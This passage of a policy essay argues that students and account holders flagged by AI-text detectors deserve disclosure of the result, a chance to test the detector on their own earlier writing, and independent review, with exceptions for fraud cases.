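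The accused person also needs a way to test the detector on their own writing. Suppose a student wrote ten essays before ChatGPT was released, and the university's detector flags two of them. A rough estimate of its false-positive rate on this student's writing is then 20%, not 1%. If AI wrote 10% of the essays being checked and the detector catches 90% of those, the chance that AI wrote the disputed essay falls from 90.9% to 33%. Ten essays are too few for a precise rate, and the student's style may have changed since, but two false flags should make any committee cautious. If only the university can use the detector, it should run this test when the student asks.

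Someone other than the accuser should also see the result, and that person should be able to reject the flag and consider drafts or witnesses. Adelphi's handling of the Newby case shows why an appeal to the person who made the original finding is not enough. In Europe, a university with access to a restricted text-watermark check should share any result it uses and run the check at an accused student's request, because the student may have no other way to get a result.

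This claim doesn't extend to every score. If students could see the result for every draft, they could revise until the detector passed their work, and restricting access would protect very little. A student who faces no consequence also has a weaker claim than one who faces a zero. But a teacher who calls a student in because of a flag should mention the flag, since the student may otherwise not know to bring drafts of the work.

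Disclosure is hardest in a fraud investigation. If a platform tells a criminal network which posts its detector flagged, it may help the network avoid detection. The platform can prevent this by using the flag only as a lead and suspending the accounts over payment complaints. The account holders can then contest the complaints without seeing the detector's score. If the platform has no evidence besides the flag, it may have to leave some fraudulent accounts open.

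Having an independent reviewer see the secret score on the account holder's behalf may be enough for a brief, reversible measure, such as holding a payment for a day. This protects the detector, but the reviewer doesn't know how the person made the work and may miss an innocent explanation. Such a review is too weak a safeguard for an expulsion or a permanent ban, so an institution that wants to impose either penalty should disclose the result or leave it out of the case.
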